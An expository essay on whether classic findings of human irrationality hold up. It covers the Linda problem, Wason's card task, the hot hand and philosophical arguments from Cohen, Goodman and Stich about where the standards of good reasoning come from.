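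This is suggestive, but it comes from 18 people who had already answered the question, and they may have looked for words that suited their answers. Something similar seems to happen in Wason's task, where Kahneman and Tversky say the reasons people gave for their choices of card were rationalisations. Also, not all the non-mathematical paraphrases excuse the answer. A story can become more plausible when it gains a detail, but it is hard to see how Linda's being a feminist bank teller could be more *possible* than her being a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman point out that the conjunction rule also holds in several non-standard theories of belief, including possibility theory.

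Hertwig and Gigerenzer also explain why people would choose a non-mathematical meaning. They argue, following the philosopher Paul Grice, that participants expect what they are told to be relevant. If "probable" has its mathematical sense, participants can compare "bank teller" with "feminist bank teller" without reading the description of Linda, so they look for a sense that makes the description useful. The argument works well when participants see only those two statements. It works less well for the list of eight, because participants need the description to judge whether Linda is more likely to be a social worker or an insurance salesperson, whatever "probable" means. Yet violations were at least as common with the list.

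The idea did make a successful prediction. If participants first say how typical Linda is of each category, the description has already served a purpose and repeating the same ranking would be pointless, so they should be readier to treat the next question as one about mathematical probability. In Hertwig and Gigerenzer's experiment, asking about typicality first reduced violations from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among participants who thought aloud. They could not explain why the drop was larger when participants thought aloud. The recordings show that not all of the improvement came from applying the rule. Of the 16 participants who thought aloud after the typicality question and ranked "feminist bank teller" last, five mentioned that one group includes the other, and seven thought nobody could be both a feminist and a bank teller.

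### Counting women like Linda

Asking for a count instead of a "probability" has a much larger effect. Hertwig and Gigerenzer described 200 women like Linda and asked how many were bank tellers and how many were both bank tellers and active feminists. None of 20 participants broke the conjunction rule in one study, and only three of 23 did in another.

Tversky and Kahneman noticed the effect in 1983 and thought that numbers of people make it easier to see that one group contains another. Hertwig and Gigerenzer tested this against their own explanation. When they described only Linda and asked "how many" without specifying the number of women, violations stayed at 16%. When they kept the 200 women but asked for the probability that one of them, picked at random, was a bank teller, violations rose to 67%. The word "probability" therefore matters a good deal, as does the form of the answer.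 People break the rule less often when they estimate numbers than when they rank statements, by about 30 percentage points according to Hertwig and Gigerenzer.

People may do better on a question about frequencies because it is clearer or because it is easier, and their better answers do not show which. Kahneman and Tversky thought that participants who gave both estimates noticed the relation between the two categories and corrected themselves. The error returned when separate groups gave one estimate each. Ralph Hertwig then objected that "and" is ambiguous too. Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party is inviting both groups, not only the people who belong to both. In a 1997 experiment of Hertwig's, one group estimated the number of "bank tellers and active feminists", and 30% of its members spontaneously asked which meaning applied. The group's average estimate was 337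 in 1,000. Another group, which read "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", averaged 125, slightly below the 132 that participants gave for bank tellers in general.

To settle the matter, Hertwig and Kahneman worked together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) report three jointly designed experiments in which different participants estimated how many of 100 people like Linda belonged to each category. Hertwig proposed the phrase "bank tellers and are feminists" as a clearer alternative and predicted that it would eliminate the effect. Kahneman predicted that it would not. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with 1,032 participants in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. The table gives the average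 estimates.

| Experiment | Bank tellers | "Bank tellers and feminists" | "Bank tellers and are feminists" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001, with one other category to estimate | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2001, with no other category | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 2001, with five others and a ranking first | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| 2021, with no other category | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

Hertwig's prediction failed in the first experiment and succeeded in the second, after the researchers removed the extra category. Kahneman suspected that people think more analytically about a category in isolation, and the effect returned when people had several categories to compare. Mellers and colleagues ended the project still disagreeing about what the results meant. The 2021 replication, under the conditions that had favoured Hertwig, found the effect equally strong with both phrases, so an ambiguous "and" probably doesn't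 cause it.

The replication also included James, a rebellious college dropout from a bohemian family. Participants estimated that 18% of people like James were Republicans and about 15% were Republicans and artists, correctly giving the combination the lower figure. The three original experiments had given mixed results for James. Asking for numbers doesn't eliminate the error, but whether it appears depends heavily on the character.

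### Betting on Linda

Another way to avoid the word "probable" is to ask people to bet. People who want to win money should bet on whichever statement is more likely to be true, whatever they think "probable" means. When Tversky and Kahneman asked participants which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56% chose "feminist bank teller", compared with the 85% who called it more probable in the same series of studies. The word may therefore account for part of the original result, but a small majority still chose a bet that could not be more likely to win.

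The dice game from the previous section used a die with four green faces and two red ones. Participants chose a sequence of colours and won $25 if it appeared on successive rolls within a series of twenty. One option was RGRRR and another was GRGRRR. The second is the first with an extra G at the front, so whenever it wins, the first wins too. Yet 65% of the 125 students who played for real money chose the second. Hertwig and Gigerenzer reply that participants may have bet on the number of reds and greens and ignored the order. Five rolls produce one green and four reds with a probability of 0.041, while six rolls produce two greens and four reds with a probability of 0.082, so GRGRRR is the better choice on that reading. Tversky and Kahneman also tried a version with RGRRRG, which adds the G to the end of the first sequence instead, and 63% still preferred the longer sequence. But RGRRRG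 also has two greens, so this result does not rule out Hertwig and Gigerenzer's reading. That reading does, however, require participants to have overlooked the instruction that the sequence itself must appear.

Later experimenters tried to close such gaps. Sides, Osherson and colleagues, in *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy*, used bets and clearly worded conjunctions, and found errors as often as when they asked about probability. Bonini, Tentori and Osherson, in *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, discouraged two misreadings at once. Participants might read "and" as "or", and might read "bank teller", beside "feminist bank teller", as a bank teller who is *not* a feminist. Participants still frequently violated the conjunction rule.

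*What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* (2020), a review chapter, describes the controls in more detail. Some experimenters reminded participants that both events had to happen for the bet to win. Some added "bank teller and not a feminist" to the options, since nobody would then read plain "bank teller" as excluding feminists. Others used diagrams afterwards to check how participants had understood "and". Under each control, most participants still made the error, though the rates were often lower than in the original studies. The chapter concludes that the early figures were somewhat inflated but that a suitable scenario can still produce errors in more than half of judgements.

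The argument over "and" continued after these experiments. Hertwig, Benz and Krauss (2008), in *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and*, attributed the apparent error to reasonable inferences about what the word means. Tentori and Crupi (2011), in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, ran two experiments with the same procedure for checking how participants understood the word, and the results contradicted that claim.

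Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 paper already contained some of the best evidence against a simple misunderstanding. They gave physicians short case histories and asked them to rank symptoms by probability. On average, 91% ranked the combination of a common and a rare symptom above the rare symptom alone. In one case the patient had a blood clot in the lungs, and the combination was shortness of breath with partial paralysis. The instructions explained that a patient could have several of the symptoms, and 60 of the 62 physicians who answered a follow-up question confirmed that they had read the task that way. In a separate discussion, other physicians who had made the error did not defend it and seemed dismayed.

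Paying for correct answers and allowing discussion both reduce the conjunction fallacy. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, found that 58% of students answering alone committed it, compared with 33% when the right answer earned $4 and 10% when students could also discuss the problem in groups of three. Charness and colleagues conclude that economists need not worry much about the fallacy. But offering the reward also told students that the question had a correct answer, which implied that the experimenter was not asking for an impression. The reward could have worked by making people think harder or by clarifying the question. The error rate also depends on the wording of the problem. Deleting the word "single" from Linda's description reduced errors among unpaid individuals from 58% to 36%.

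Even if participants understood the question, they may have answered it with the wrong quantity. The 2020 chapter describes an experiment about a person with a degree in violin performance. Participants chose the most probable of three statements: that the person is an expert mountaineer, that the person is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons, or that the person is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella. Owning an umbrella is more probable than giving lessons, but the degree is better evidence for the lessons. Of the participants who wrongly chose a conjunction, 83% chose the one with the music lessons. People seem to report how strongly the evidence supports the added detail, and they are quite good at judging support. By that standard there is nothing wrong with preferring "feminist bank teller". But people also bet on the same basis, even though a bet pays out only if the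 whole statement is true.

In *The conjunction fallacy in rats*, González, Sadeghi and colleagues (2023) report a comparable pattern in animals that cannot misread a question. They trained rats to press a lever for food in response to certain sounds, alone or together with a light. When they covered the bulb so that the rats could not tell whether the light was on, the rats behaved as if it most likely was. This is weak evidence about the Linda problem, because guessing that a hidden light is on differs from ranking a conjunction above one of its parts.

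Misreading therefore explains only part of the original 86%, and the conjunction rule remains the right standard for anyone trying to say what is likely or to win a bet. Hertwig and Gigerenzer's work is a stronger objection to what some writers inferred from the rate. They quote the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who concluded that human minds are not built to work by the rules of probability. Gigerenzer notes that by the age of eight most children can tell that a box with brown and white wooden beads holds more wooden beads than brown ones. Small changes of wording also move the error rate from over 80% to under 20%, so no single percentage from such studies can measure how irrational people are.

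### Wason's cards as a way of gathering evidence

Wason's participants had to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Logically, the cards to turn over are the A and the 7, but most people choose the A and the 4. The leading defence of these participants is that they were performing well at a task other than checking four cards. Few have suggested that they misunderstood the ordinary word "if", as Linda's readers may have misunderstood "probable".

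The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater set out this defence in 1994, in *A rational analysis of the selection task as optimal data selection*. They treat the four cards as a sample from a large deck and the participant as investigating whether the rule holds for the whole deck. The participant considers two hypotheses. Either the rule holds and every card with a vowel has an even number, or the letters and numbers are unrelated. The best card to turn is the one expected to most reduce uncertainty about which hypothesis is true.

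The measure of uncertainty comes from information theory:

I = −Σ P(Mᵢ) log₂ P(Mᵢ)

Here P(Mᵢ) is the probability that the participant gives to hypothesis i. With two equally likely hypotheses, I is 1 bit, and it falls to 0 when one of them is certain. A card has several possible results k, so its expected information gain is

E(gain) = I(before) − Σₖ P(k) × I(after seeing k).

Suppose that vowels are on 10% of the cards, and that even numbers are on 10% of the cards without a vowel and, if the rule is false, on 10% of the rest as well. The participant starts with even odds and turns the A. If the rule holds, the other side is certain to be even. If it doesn't, the other side has a 90% chance of being odd. The overall chance of an odd number is therefore 0.45, and this result would settle the matter. The chance of an even number is 0.55, and it would raise the probability of the rule from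 0.5 to 0.91, leaving 0.44 bits of uncertainty. The expected gain is 1 − 0.55 × 0.44 ≈ 0.76 bits. The same calculation for the other cards, and for a deck in which the two figures are 50% instead of 10%, gives these values:

| Card | Gain in bits, at 10% | Gain in bits, at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| T | 0 | 0 |

When vowels and even numbers are rare, turning the 4 is about three times as informative as turning the 7. When they are common, the logician's choice of A and 7 is best. Rarity matters because most cards with an odd number would have a consonant on the back whether or not the rule held, so turning one usually reveals little about the rule. For the same reason, someone who suspects that a mushroom makes people ill will talk to people who ate it and people who are ill before talking to the thousands who feel fine.

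The ranking in the 10% column matches how often people choose each card. In the experiments that Oaksford and Chater collected, 89% of participants turned the card corresponding to the A, 62% the 4, 25% the 7 and 16% the T. The theory also predicts that people will choose the 7 more often when vowels are more common, and the psychologist Kris Kirby found an effect of this kind in 1994 with other materials. Later tests gave conflicting results. In 1999, Klaus Oberauer and colleagues let participants learn how common the properties were before choosing, and found that this made little difference. In 2003, Oaksford and Moyra Wakefield presented the cards one at a time, in numbers that reflected how common each kind was, and found the predicted effect. People may thus respond to rarity only when the experiment makes it easy to notice.

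The assumption of rarity fits Wason's own materials poorly. Five letters in 26 are vowels, but half of all whole numbers are even. With those figures, the model assigns about 0.10 bits to the 7 and 0.02 to the 4, so the logical choice is much more informative. Oaksford and Chater can answer that people unthinkingly apply to letters and numbers a habit from everyday life, where most things are not ravens and most are not black. That is believable, but it changes the defence from claiming that the 4 is the best choice for this task to claiming that people choose it out of a habit that is sensible elsewhere.

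The model doesn't determine how many cards to turn, either. The 7 has some value even at 10%, so if there is no penalty for turning cards, a participant who wants information should turn the A, the 4 *and* the 7. The usual instruction to choose only the necessary cards discourages this, but "necessary" comes from the logical version of the task. The standard instructions also concern four particular cards. If the rule is only about those four, there is no wider deck to learn about, and turning the 4 cannot show that the rule is false.

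Crupi and Girotto see the dispute as one about translation. Oaksford and Chater read the rule as a statement about how often vowels go with even numbers in a whole deck, and one can accept that reading without doubting classical logic. Crupi and Girotto are right about the logic, but Oaksford and Chater also changed the participant's objective from finding out whether a statement is true to learning as much as possible from each card, so success is judged by a different standard. A later section considers whether a theory that fits people's choices this well also tells them how they *ought* to choose.

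Optimal data selection weakens the original charge more than the replies about Linda weakened the conjunction fallacy. Someone who picks the 4 may be following a good method for testing general claims or may have confused the rule with its converse, and it is hard to tell which from the experiments. But a participant who understood that only the four cards mattered and still did not turn over the 7 made a mistake.

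### The hot hand

Basketball players and fans believe in the "hot hand", the idea that a player who has just made several shots in a row is more likely than usual to make the next. In *The Hot Hand in Basketball*, a 1985 paper, Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky argued that this belief is a cognitive illusion. Of the 100 fans they surveyed, 91 held it. When asked about an imaginary player who makes half of all shots, the fans guessed on average that the player would make 61% of shots after a hit and 42% after a miss.

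The most carefully controlled test involved 26 players from Cornell University's teams. Each took about 100 shots from a distance at which they made roughly half. For each player, the researchers calculated the hit rate on shots that followed three hits in a row and on shots that followed three misses in a row. They expected the two rates to be equal if the hot hand did not exist. The averages were 49% and 45%, too close to count as a reliable difference.

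No one had misunderstood the question, and no rival theory was involved. The researchers applied probability theory and got the expected result wrong. In a short series of coin flips, the average proportion of heads after heads is less than a half, even if the coin is fair. Three flips are enough to show it:

| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Heads among them | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
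| TTT | 0 | – | – |
| TTH | 0 | – | – |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | ½ |
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 1 |

All eight sequences are equally likely. In two of them no flip follows a head, so the proportion is undefined. The average for the other six is (0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + ½ + 1) / 6 = 5/12, or about 42%.

Each flip is independent of the last. Across all eight sequences, eight flips follow a head, and four of them are heads. The average falls below a half because it gives each sequence the same weight. HHH contains two flips that follow a head and HTT contains only one, but both sequences count equally. Sequences with many heads supply more of the flips that follow a head, and the average gives them too little weight. A researcher who computes one proportion for each player and then averages across players weights the data in the same way.

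Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo proved the general result in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* (2018). The distortion shrinks as the series gets longer but grows with the length of the streak. In 100 flips of a fair coin, the expected proportion of heads is about 46% after three heads in a row and, by symmetry, about 54% after three tails. Players with no hot hand should therefore have done about eight percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses, but the Cornell players did slightly better after three hits. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for the distortion, the average difference grew to more than ten points, so the Cornell data supported the belief in the hot hand that they had seemed to refute.

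Pooling all the players' shots to avoid the problem would introduce an error in the other direction. Good shooters produce most of the streaks of hits, so in a single pooled proportion the shots that follow streaks would look unusually successful. A safer method is to shuffle the order of each player's hits and misses thousands of times and see how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the real one.

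David Ritzwoller and Joseph Romano studied tests of this kind in a 2022 paper and were more cautious than Miller and Sanjurjo about the Cornell data. After allowing for the number of players tested, they found clear evidence against randomness for only one shooter, and they concluded that measuring the size of the effect would take far more data. Miller and Sanjurjo have found further evidence of hot shooting in professional three-point contests. The mathematical correction is not in dispute, but it remains unclear how many players have a hot hand and how strong it is.

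People can therefore no longer be called biased just for believing in the hot hand, though they may still exaggerate it. The fans' guesses imply a gap of 19 points after a *single* shot, which is probably too much, but to show that, a researcher would have to compare their guesses with a good estimate of the true gap. The 1985 study used zero as the right answer, so it counted any belief in the effect as an error.

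Another case besides the hot hand is an experiment in which participants imagine a patient with two symptoms and two equally likely diagnoses. They learn that 65% of people with disease H have the first symptom, and they may look up one more figure. Most ask how common the *second* symptom is in disease H. Researchers called this a bias, "pseudodiagnosticity", because a percentage for one disease seems useless without the matching percentage for the other. Crupi and Girotto report that a 2009 analysis by Crupi and colleagues found that the popular choice was the best one by those researchers' own Bayesian standard.

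A simplified calculation shows how this can happen, assuming that the symptoms occur independently within each disease and that any unknown percentage is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Someone who looks up nothing and picks the likelier diagnosis will be right about 57% of the time. This rises to about 62% if they look up how common the first symptom is in the other disease, which was supposed to be the correct choice, and to about 65% if they make the popular choice instead. Defenders of the original research disputed the 2009 analysis, but according to Crupi and Girotto, they offered a new account of the task instead of trying to revive the old one.

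### Other findings open to the same doubts

The rule that confidence should match accuracy is sound, but studies of overconfidence can make well-calibrated people seem to break it by using a biased sample of questions. Gigerenzer gives the example of asking whether Rome or New York is further south. Rome is warmer, which is normally a good clue that a city is further south, but New York is the right answer. If experimenters choose many questions like this, people who rely on clues that usually work will look overconfident. Gigerenzer cites a review by Peter Juslin and colleagues of 130 studies, in which the overconfidence disappeared across the 35 studies that had drawn their questions at random.

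The experiment with engineers and lawyers is open to doubt because participants had to judge for themselves how strongly each personality sketch suggested an engineer. Gigerenzer notes that a Bayesian analysis that accounts for how they might judge this gives different correct answers from those the original researchers used. A researcher could still show that people give too little weight to the proportions of engineers and lawyers (30% and 70%), but would first have to find out how each participant judged the sketch.

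The effect of a random number on people's estimates is much safer to call a bias. An odd reading of the question should shift the answers equally in both groups, whichever number they saw, and no theory of good evidence supports using a random number. Comparing two medians also leaves very little room for a mistake in the expected result.

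## Intuition as the source of the rules of reasoning

People who disagree about the Linda problem or the four-card task mostly agree that logic and probability theory are correct, but they can still ask why anyone should reason by them. The philosopher Edward Stein called the view that reasoning well means following principles based on logic, probability theory and the like the "Standard Picture". Samuels, Stich and Faucher (1999), in *Reason and Rationality*, point out that these principles do not follow from the theories alone. None of the axioms of probability is about what a person should believe.

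Turning a theorem into a rule of reasoning looks trivial for the conjunction rule. "Wet and windy" cannot be more probable than "wet", so nobody should believe that it is. Logic is harder to convert into rules. Suppose Anna believes that a shop opens every day, which entails that it is open today. If people had to believe whatever their beliefs entail, Anna would have to believe that the shop is open while standing in front of its locked door. She should instead give up the belief that it opens every day. The philosophers Gilbert Harman and Alvin Goldman used this kind of case to argue against deriving rules of reasoning directly from logic. A weaker principle, which only forbids people to deny what their beliefs entail, avoids the problem. But there are indefinitely many ways to turn theorems into rules, and several rival logics and theories of probability to start from. Samuels and colleagues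 suspect that a principled way of choosing will be very hard to find.

One influential proposal is to choose the principles that fit people's own judgements about which inferences are good.

### Goodman's proposal

Nelson Goodman made this proposal in *Fact, Fiction and Forecast*, a book from the 1950s, in answer to a problem of David Hume's. Bread has nourished people in the past, but what justifies the belief that it will nourish them tomorrow? Goodman thought it was a mistake to ask for a guarantee, which nobody can give, and looked instead at how people justify inferences of any kind. They show that an inference follows a valid rule, and they decide whether a rule is valid by checking it against particular inferences that they accept. *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning* (Stich and Nisbett, 1980) quotes Goodman's account of what happens when a rule and an inference conflict.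 People change a rule if it leads to an inference they are unwilling to accept, and they give up an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change.

Someone has this kind of conflict if they accept the conjunction rule but still think Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. They can withdraw the judgement about Linda or restrict the rule, perhaps to games of chance. Goodman does not say how to choose between them.

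John Rawls, who adapted the method for moral philosophy, called the resulting agreement "reflective equilibrium". In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person's rules of inference fit their judgements about particular inferences. In wide reflective equilibrium, the rules and judgements must also fit the person's other convictions, such as those about meaning, knowledge or how the mind works. Goodman admitted that the procedure looks circular, a charge that the next section examines.

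In *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, Stich (1988) distinguishes two readings of the proposal. On the first, reaching equilibrium is good evidence that a rule is justified, as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever. On the second, which is how Stich reads Goodman, being justified consists in reaching equilibrium. If equilibrium is only evidence, a rule that everyone accepts on reflection could still be a bad one. On the second reading it could not, and psychologists would have no grounds for calling it a source of bias. Facts about what people accept would then settle how they ought to reason, which is why Buckwalter and Stich (2011), in *Competence, reflective equilibrium, and dual-system theories*, present the method as a challenge to critics of inferences from "is" to "ought".

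### Cohen's argument

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen turned Goodman's method against heuristics-and-biases research in *Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?* (1981), and answered the question in the title with a no. Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, sets out the argument, which has four steps:

1. A theory of how people ought to reason has to rest on intuitions, meaning people's immediate and untutored inclinations to judge that something is so. The theorist looks for the simplest set of principles that yields most of them.
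2. A psychological theory of people's underlying ability to reason, their "competence", rests on the same intuitions, and psychologists should systematise them in the same way.
3. The two theories therefore contain the same principles, so the competence of normal adults cannot fall short of the standard.
4. When people do reason badly in an experiment, the cause must be something other than their competence.

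Cohen accepts that people make many mistakes. But if psychologists discovered that people's competence differed from what philosophers had assumed, the intuitions it produced would be new evidence about the standard of correct reasoning. Philosophers would have to revise the standard, and people would then meet it again.

Cohen took the idea of competence from linguistics, where Noam Chomsky had introduced it. Samuels and colleagues illustrate it with the sentence "What what what he wanted cost would buy in Germany was amazing." The sentence is grammatical, though almost everyone's first reaction is that it is not English. It means that the thing he wanted cost a certain amount, and what that amount would buy in Germany was amazing. In Chomsky's theory, speakers have an unconscious grammar that permits the sentence, but their short-term memory can't keep track of it. This grammar is their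 competence. Their performance is what they actually say and judge, which also depends on memory, attention, and whether they are tired, drunk or angry.

Cohen thinks errors in reasoning are like failures to follow a sentence in one's own language. A linguist who collected thousands of slips of the tongue would learn a lot about memory and attention, but would never find that the speakers had the wrong grammar for their own language. Similarly, Cohen thinks no number of wrong answers could show that people have the wrong rules of reasoning.

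Some psychologists had drawn the opposite conclusion. In 1976 Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein wrote that people seem to "lack the correct programs for many important judgmental tasks". Kahneman and Tversky described errors of application, which resemble Cohen's slips of performance, but they thought that experiments could also reveal errors of comprehension.

### Which intuitions count?

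Cohen lets the theorist disregard scattered intuitions that do not fit, as physicists tolerate small departures from the ideal gas laws. This is reasonable for slips of the tongue, but a bias is by definition systematic. More than 80% of the people who ranked the statements about Linda had the same untutored inclination. A theory built on such inclinations should presumably include this one, and then it could not also include the conjunction rule. Cohen could defend the rule by pointing out that most people also accept it when they see it stated, but then people's intuitions conflict, and Cohen needs a way to decide which to keep.

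Kahneman's reply to Cohen has an apt title, *Who shall be the arbiter of our intuitions?* (1981). Kahneman complained that Cohen recognised only two kinds of error, pardonable ones by participants and unpardonable ones by psychologists. Kahneman and Tversky returned to the argument in 1983, in a commentary called *Can irrationality be intelligently discussed?*

Their squash players, who changed their minds about whether the length of a game matters, make the question in Kahneman's title awkward for Cohen. If the players' first answer counts as the evidence, the standard would include a mistake that simple arithmetic exposes. If their second thoughts count, the evidence is no longer untutored. Cohen's best reply is that the first answer was a slip, which is believable for people who knew some statistics. The same reply is much less believable for mistakes about regression to the average, which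 many educated people find counterintuitive and accept, if at all, because statisticians do.

Slips should also become rarer when people get a chance to notice them. Stich describes a version of Wason's task in which cards were half covered and the rule was that a card with a circle on the left has a circle on the right. Only five of 128 university students chose the right cards to uncover. Experimenters then uncovered a card that many participants had not asked to see, and it refuted the rule. Many agreed that it did but still insisted that they had not needed to see it, which does not look like a lapse of attention. On the other hand, 22 of 24 participants in one experiment succeeded with the rule about sealed letters and stamps. Cohen could take this to show that everyone has the logical competence and that unfamiliar materials obstruct it. A critic could say that people have a competence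 for familiar rules about post and nothing more general. The results fit both accounts, so the distinction between competence and performance is of little help until someone says in advance which errors would count as failures of competence and which as failures of performance.

### One competence or many?

The second and third steps of Cohen's argument assume that all normal people share one competence. Stich points out that the comparison with language suggests otherwise, since French and Korean speakers have different grammars. Linguists see no sense in asking which grammar is correct, but people do ask which of two ways of reasoning is better. If competences differ, Cohen's method produces several standards and no way to choose among them.

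Cohen could say that each person's competence sets the standard for that person, but then a stupid inference is acceptable whenever it follows the reasoner's own stupid rules. He could instead use the majority's competence as the standard. But there may be no competence that a majority shares, and if there is one, it probably ignores regression to the mean, which would make ignoring regression correct.

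It is unclear how much reasoning competences differ. Stich called substantial differences "extremely plausible" in 1985, but in the 1988 paper he described the evidence as fragmentary and very hard to interpret. Samuels and colleagues were no more certain in 1999. But Cohen's argument requires the competences to be the same, and the only support Stich found for this in Cohen's writings was a brief suggestion that competence may be innate.

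A later dispute about people's competence set heuristics-and-biases researchers against evolutionary psychologists, who study the mind as a product of natural selection. A writer in the first camp called humans "a species that is uniformly probability-blind". The second camp thought it absurd that evolution would leave people with no instinct for probability. Samuels, Stich and Bishop argued in *Ending the Rationality Wars* (2002) that most of this disagreement was rhetoric. One camp had shown that people's intuitive answers break the appropriate rules on many problems, and the other had shown that they follow the rules on many others, such as problems about frequencies, so both can be right. Samuels and Stich defend a similar "middle way" in *Rationality and Psychology* (2004).

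That sensibly settles how often people go wrong, but only where both camps compare the answers with the same rules. Gigerenzer, a leading figure in the second camp, doubted that the usual rules apply to single events such as Linda's being a bank teller. In the 1999 paper, Samuels and colleagues argue that this doubt would not excuse the participants. If the probability that Linda is a bank teller is meaningless, participants should respond to a question about it with "Huh?", as they should to "Is Linda taller than?", and anyone who gives a number has made a mistake. The argument works against the claim that participants took the question to be meaningless, but not against the suggestion that they gave "probable" some other meaning. In any case, *Ending the Rationality Wars* does not affect Cohen's first premise, because counting violations of a rule does not explain where the rule gets its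 authority.

### The gambler's fallacy

Stich and Nisbett had attacked the idea behind that premise a year before Cohen's paper appeared. They asked which rules would pass Goodman's test if psychologists applied it to people, and their main example was the gambler's fallacy. Many gamblers believe that a number which has not come up for a long time is more likely to come up next. They bet accordingly, and Stich and Nisbett see no reason to think they would reject the rule if someone stated it to them. Educated people have endorsed the rule too. Henry Coppée, who had been professor of philosophy at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote in an 1874 edition of his *Elements of Logic* that if a face of a die fails to appear in very many throws, its chances grow until they are close to certainty.

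Coppée seems to have confused two probabilities. Before the first throw, the chance of at least one six in 20 throws of a fair die is 1 − (5/6)²⁰, or about 97%. But someone who has already thrown 19 times without a six still has a one in six chance on the last throw, because the throws are independent. Similar reasoning is sound in other cases, such as when a person waiting for a working lift thinks it is more and more likely to arrive in the next few seconds as the minutes pass.

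Stich and Nisbett also describe experiments on whether a treatment works. In data of the kind participants saw, 581 of 664 treated patients recovered, as did 287 of 328 untreated ones. Both rates are 87.5%, so the treatment made no difference. Many participants inferred from the large number of treated patients who recovered that the treatment worked, and they were prepared to defend this way of reasoning as a general rule. Their rule and their inferences agree, so Goodman would have to call both justified.

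Stich and Nisbett admit that some of their cases rest on anecdote and guesses about what further research would find. A defender of Goodman can therefore reply that the gambler's rule would not survive real reflection. Stich and Nisbett agree that people often give up the rule when asked how past throws could affect the next one, but they think people can also be talked into bad rules. They told a few participants that a fair coin must produce about equal numbers of heads and tails in the long run, so a run of heads has to be followed by extra tails. Some participants began to waver, and Stich and Nisbett stopped there, citing moral reasons.

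The two arguments are less equally strong than they appear, because the one for the gambler's fallacy contains an error that further reflection can find. After ten heads in a row, another 1,000 flips should produce about 500 heads, for a total of about 510 heads in 1,010 flips, or 50.5%. The proportion approaches a half without any extra tails because the first ten flips become a tiny part of the total. A gambler who thought for long enough might well reach the right rule.

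In a 1988 paper, Stich replied that if being justified simply *is* being in equilibrium, then no bad rule can be able to pass the test, and nobody can know that without looking at how actual people reflect. The objection succeeds if some group could think the matter over and keep the gambler's fallacy. Goodman's defenders could accept that the rule is justified for that group. Stich had heard people say so in conversation but knew of no one who had defended it in print.

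### Wider reflection and better reasoners

One repair is to require wide reflective equilibrium. The gambler's rule would then have to fit the gambler's beliefs about what causes dice to fall as they do, which it probably doesn't. But it is very hard to find out whether any rule is in wide equilibrium for anyone, since few people have worked through their views on knowledge and meaning. Adding those views can also support the fallacy, because many people hold outlandish philosophical opinions. A gambler who believes in fate, for example, could make the fallacy fit everything else they think.

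Stich and Nisbett preferred to change whose equilibrium counts. In their first revision, a rule is justified if it fits the reflective practice of experts on that kind of inference. The gambler's rule fails this test, as does the rule about treatments. The revision also matches how psychologists mark answers, which is by comparing them with what statisticians and logicians accept. It also fits the common-sense view that a person is foolish to keep believing their own proof after all the leading mathematicians have rejected it.

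Deferring to experts means giving up Cohen's conclusion, because ordinary people can then fall short of the standard. It also means that *untutored* intuition is no longer the evidence for the standard. Samuels and colleagues report that 85% of a group of graduate students in decision science ranked Linda as more probably a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. If experts deserve deference, they deserve it for what they accept after working a problem through, not for their first impressions.

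Stich and Nisbett found a difficulty with their own revision. Suppose a rebel says, "The experts reject this rule, but I have thought about it and they are wrong." The rebel may be unwise, but does not seem to be contradicting themselves, as they would be if "justified" meant "accepted by the experts". In Stich and Nisbett's next version, a person who calls a rule justified means that it fits the reflective practice of whichever people the speaker considers appropriate. This lets the rebel disagree without contradiction, but it has a serious drawback. When two people recognise different authorities, Stich and Nisbett say, their dispute is like a political one, and social power, personal style or historical accident may settle it.

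A whole community of experts can also be wrong. Stich imagines one that adopts absurd rules under the influence of ideology or drugs, and the philosophers Earl Conee and Richard Feldman raise the case of followers who take a charismatic guru for an authority. Coppée is a less fanciful example, since he was a professor who had written a logic textbook and would have looked like an expert to most students in 1874. Counting only people who reason well as experts could exclude him, but picking those people requires a standard of good reasoning.

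### Stich's relativism

By 1988 Stich had stopped looking for a better version of reflective equilibrium. The search depended on the assumption that if philosophers could work out exactly what people mean by "justified", they would know how people ought to reason. Stich objected that the meaning of "justified" is as much a product of one's culture as the ways of reasoning it is supposed to assess. According to a study by Barry Hallen and J. O. Sodipo, for example, the Yoruba of West Africa do not separate knowledge from mere true belief as English speakers do. They mainly distinguish what people have witnessed for themselves from what they have inferred or heard from others. The second category ranks lower, and it includes most of what English speakers call scientific knowledge.

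If another culture reasons very differently from ours and each culture's reasoning meets its own standards, Stich thinks this gives neither culture a reason to prefer its own way. A review of Stich's *Collected Papers, Volume 2* frames the question as whose intuitions to use: those of ordinary people, analytic philosophers, Westerners in general, East Asians or the Yanomami. Only people who value their inherited standards for their own sake could be satisfied with the answer "ours".

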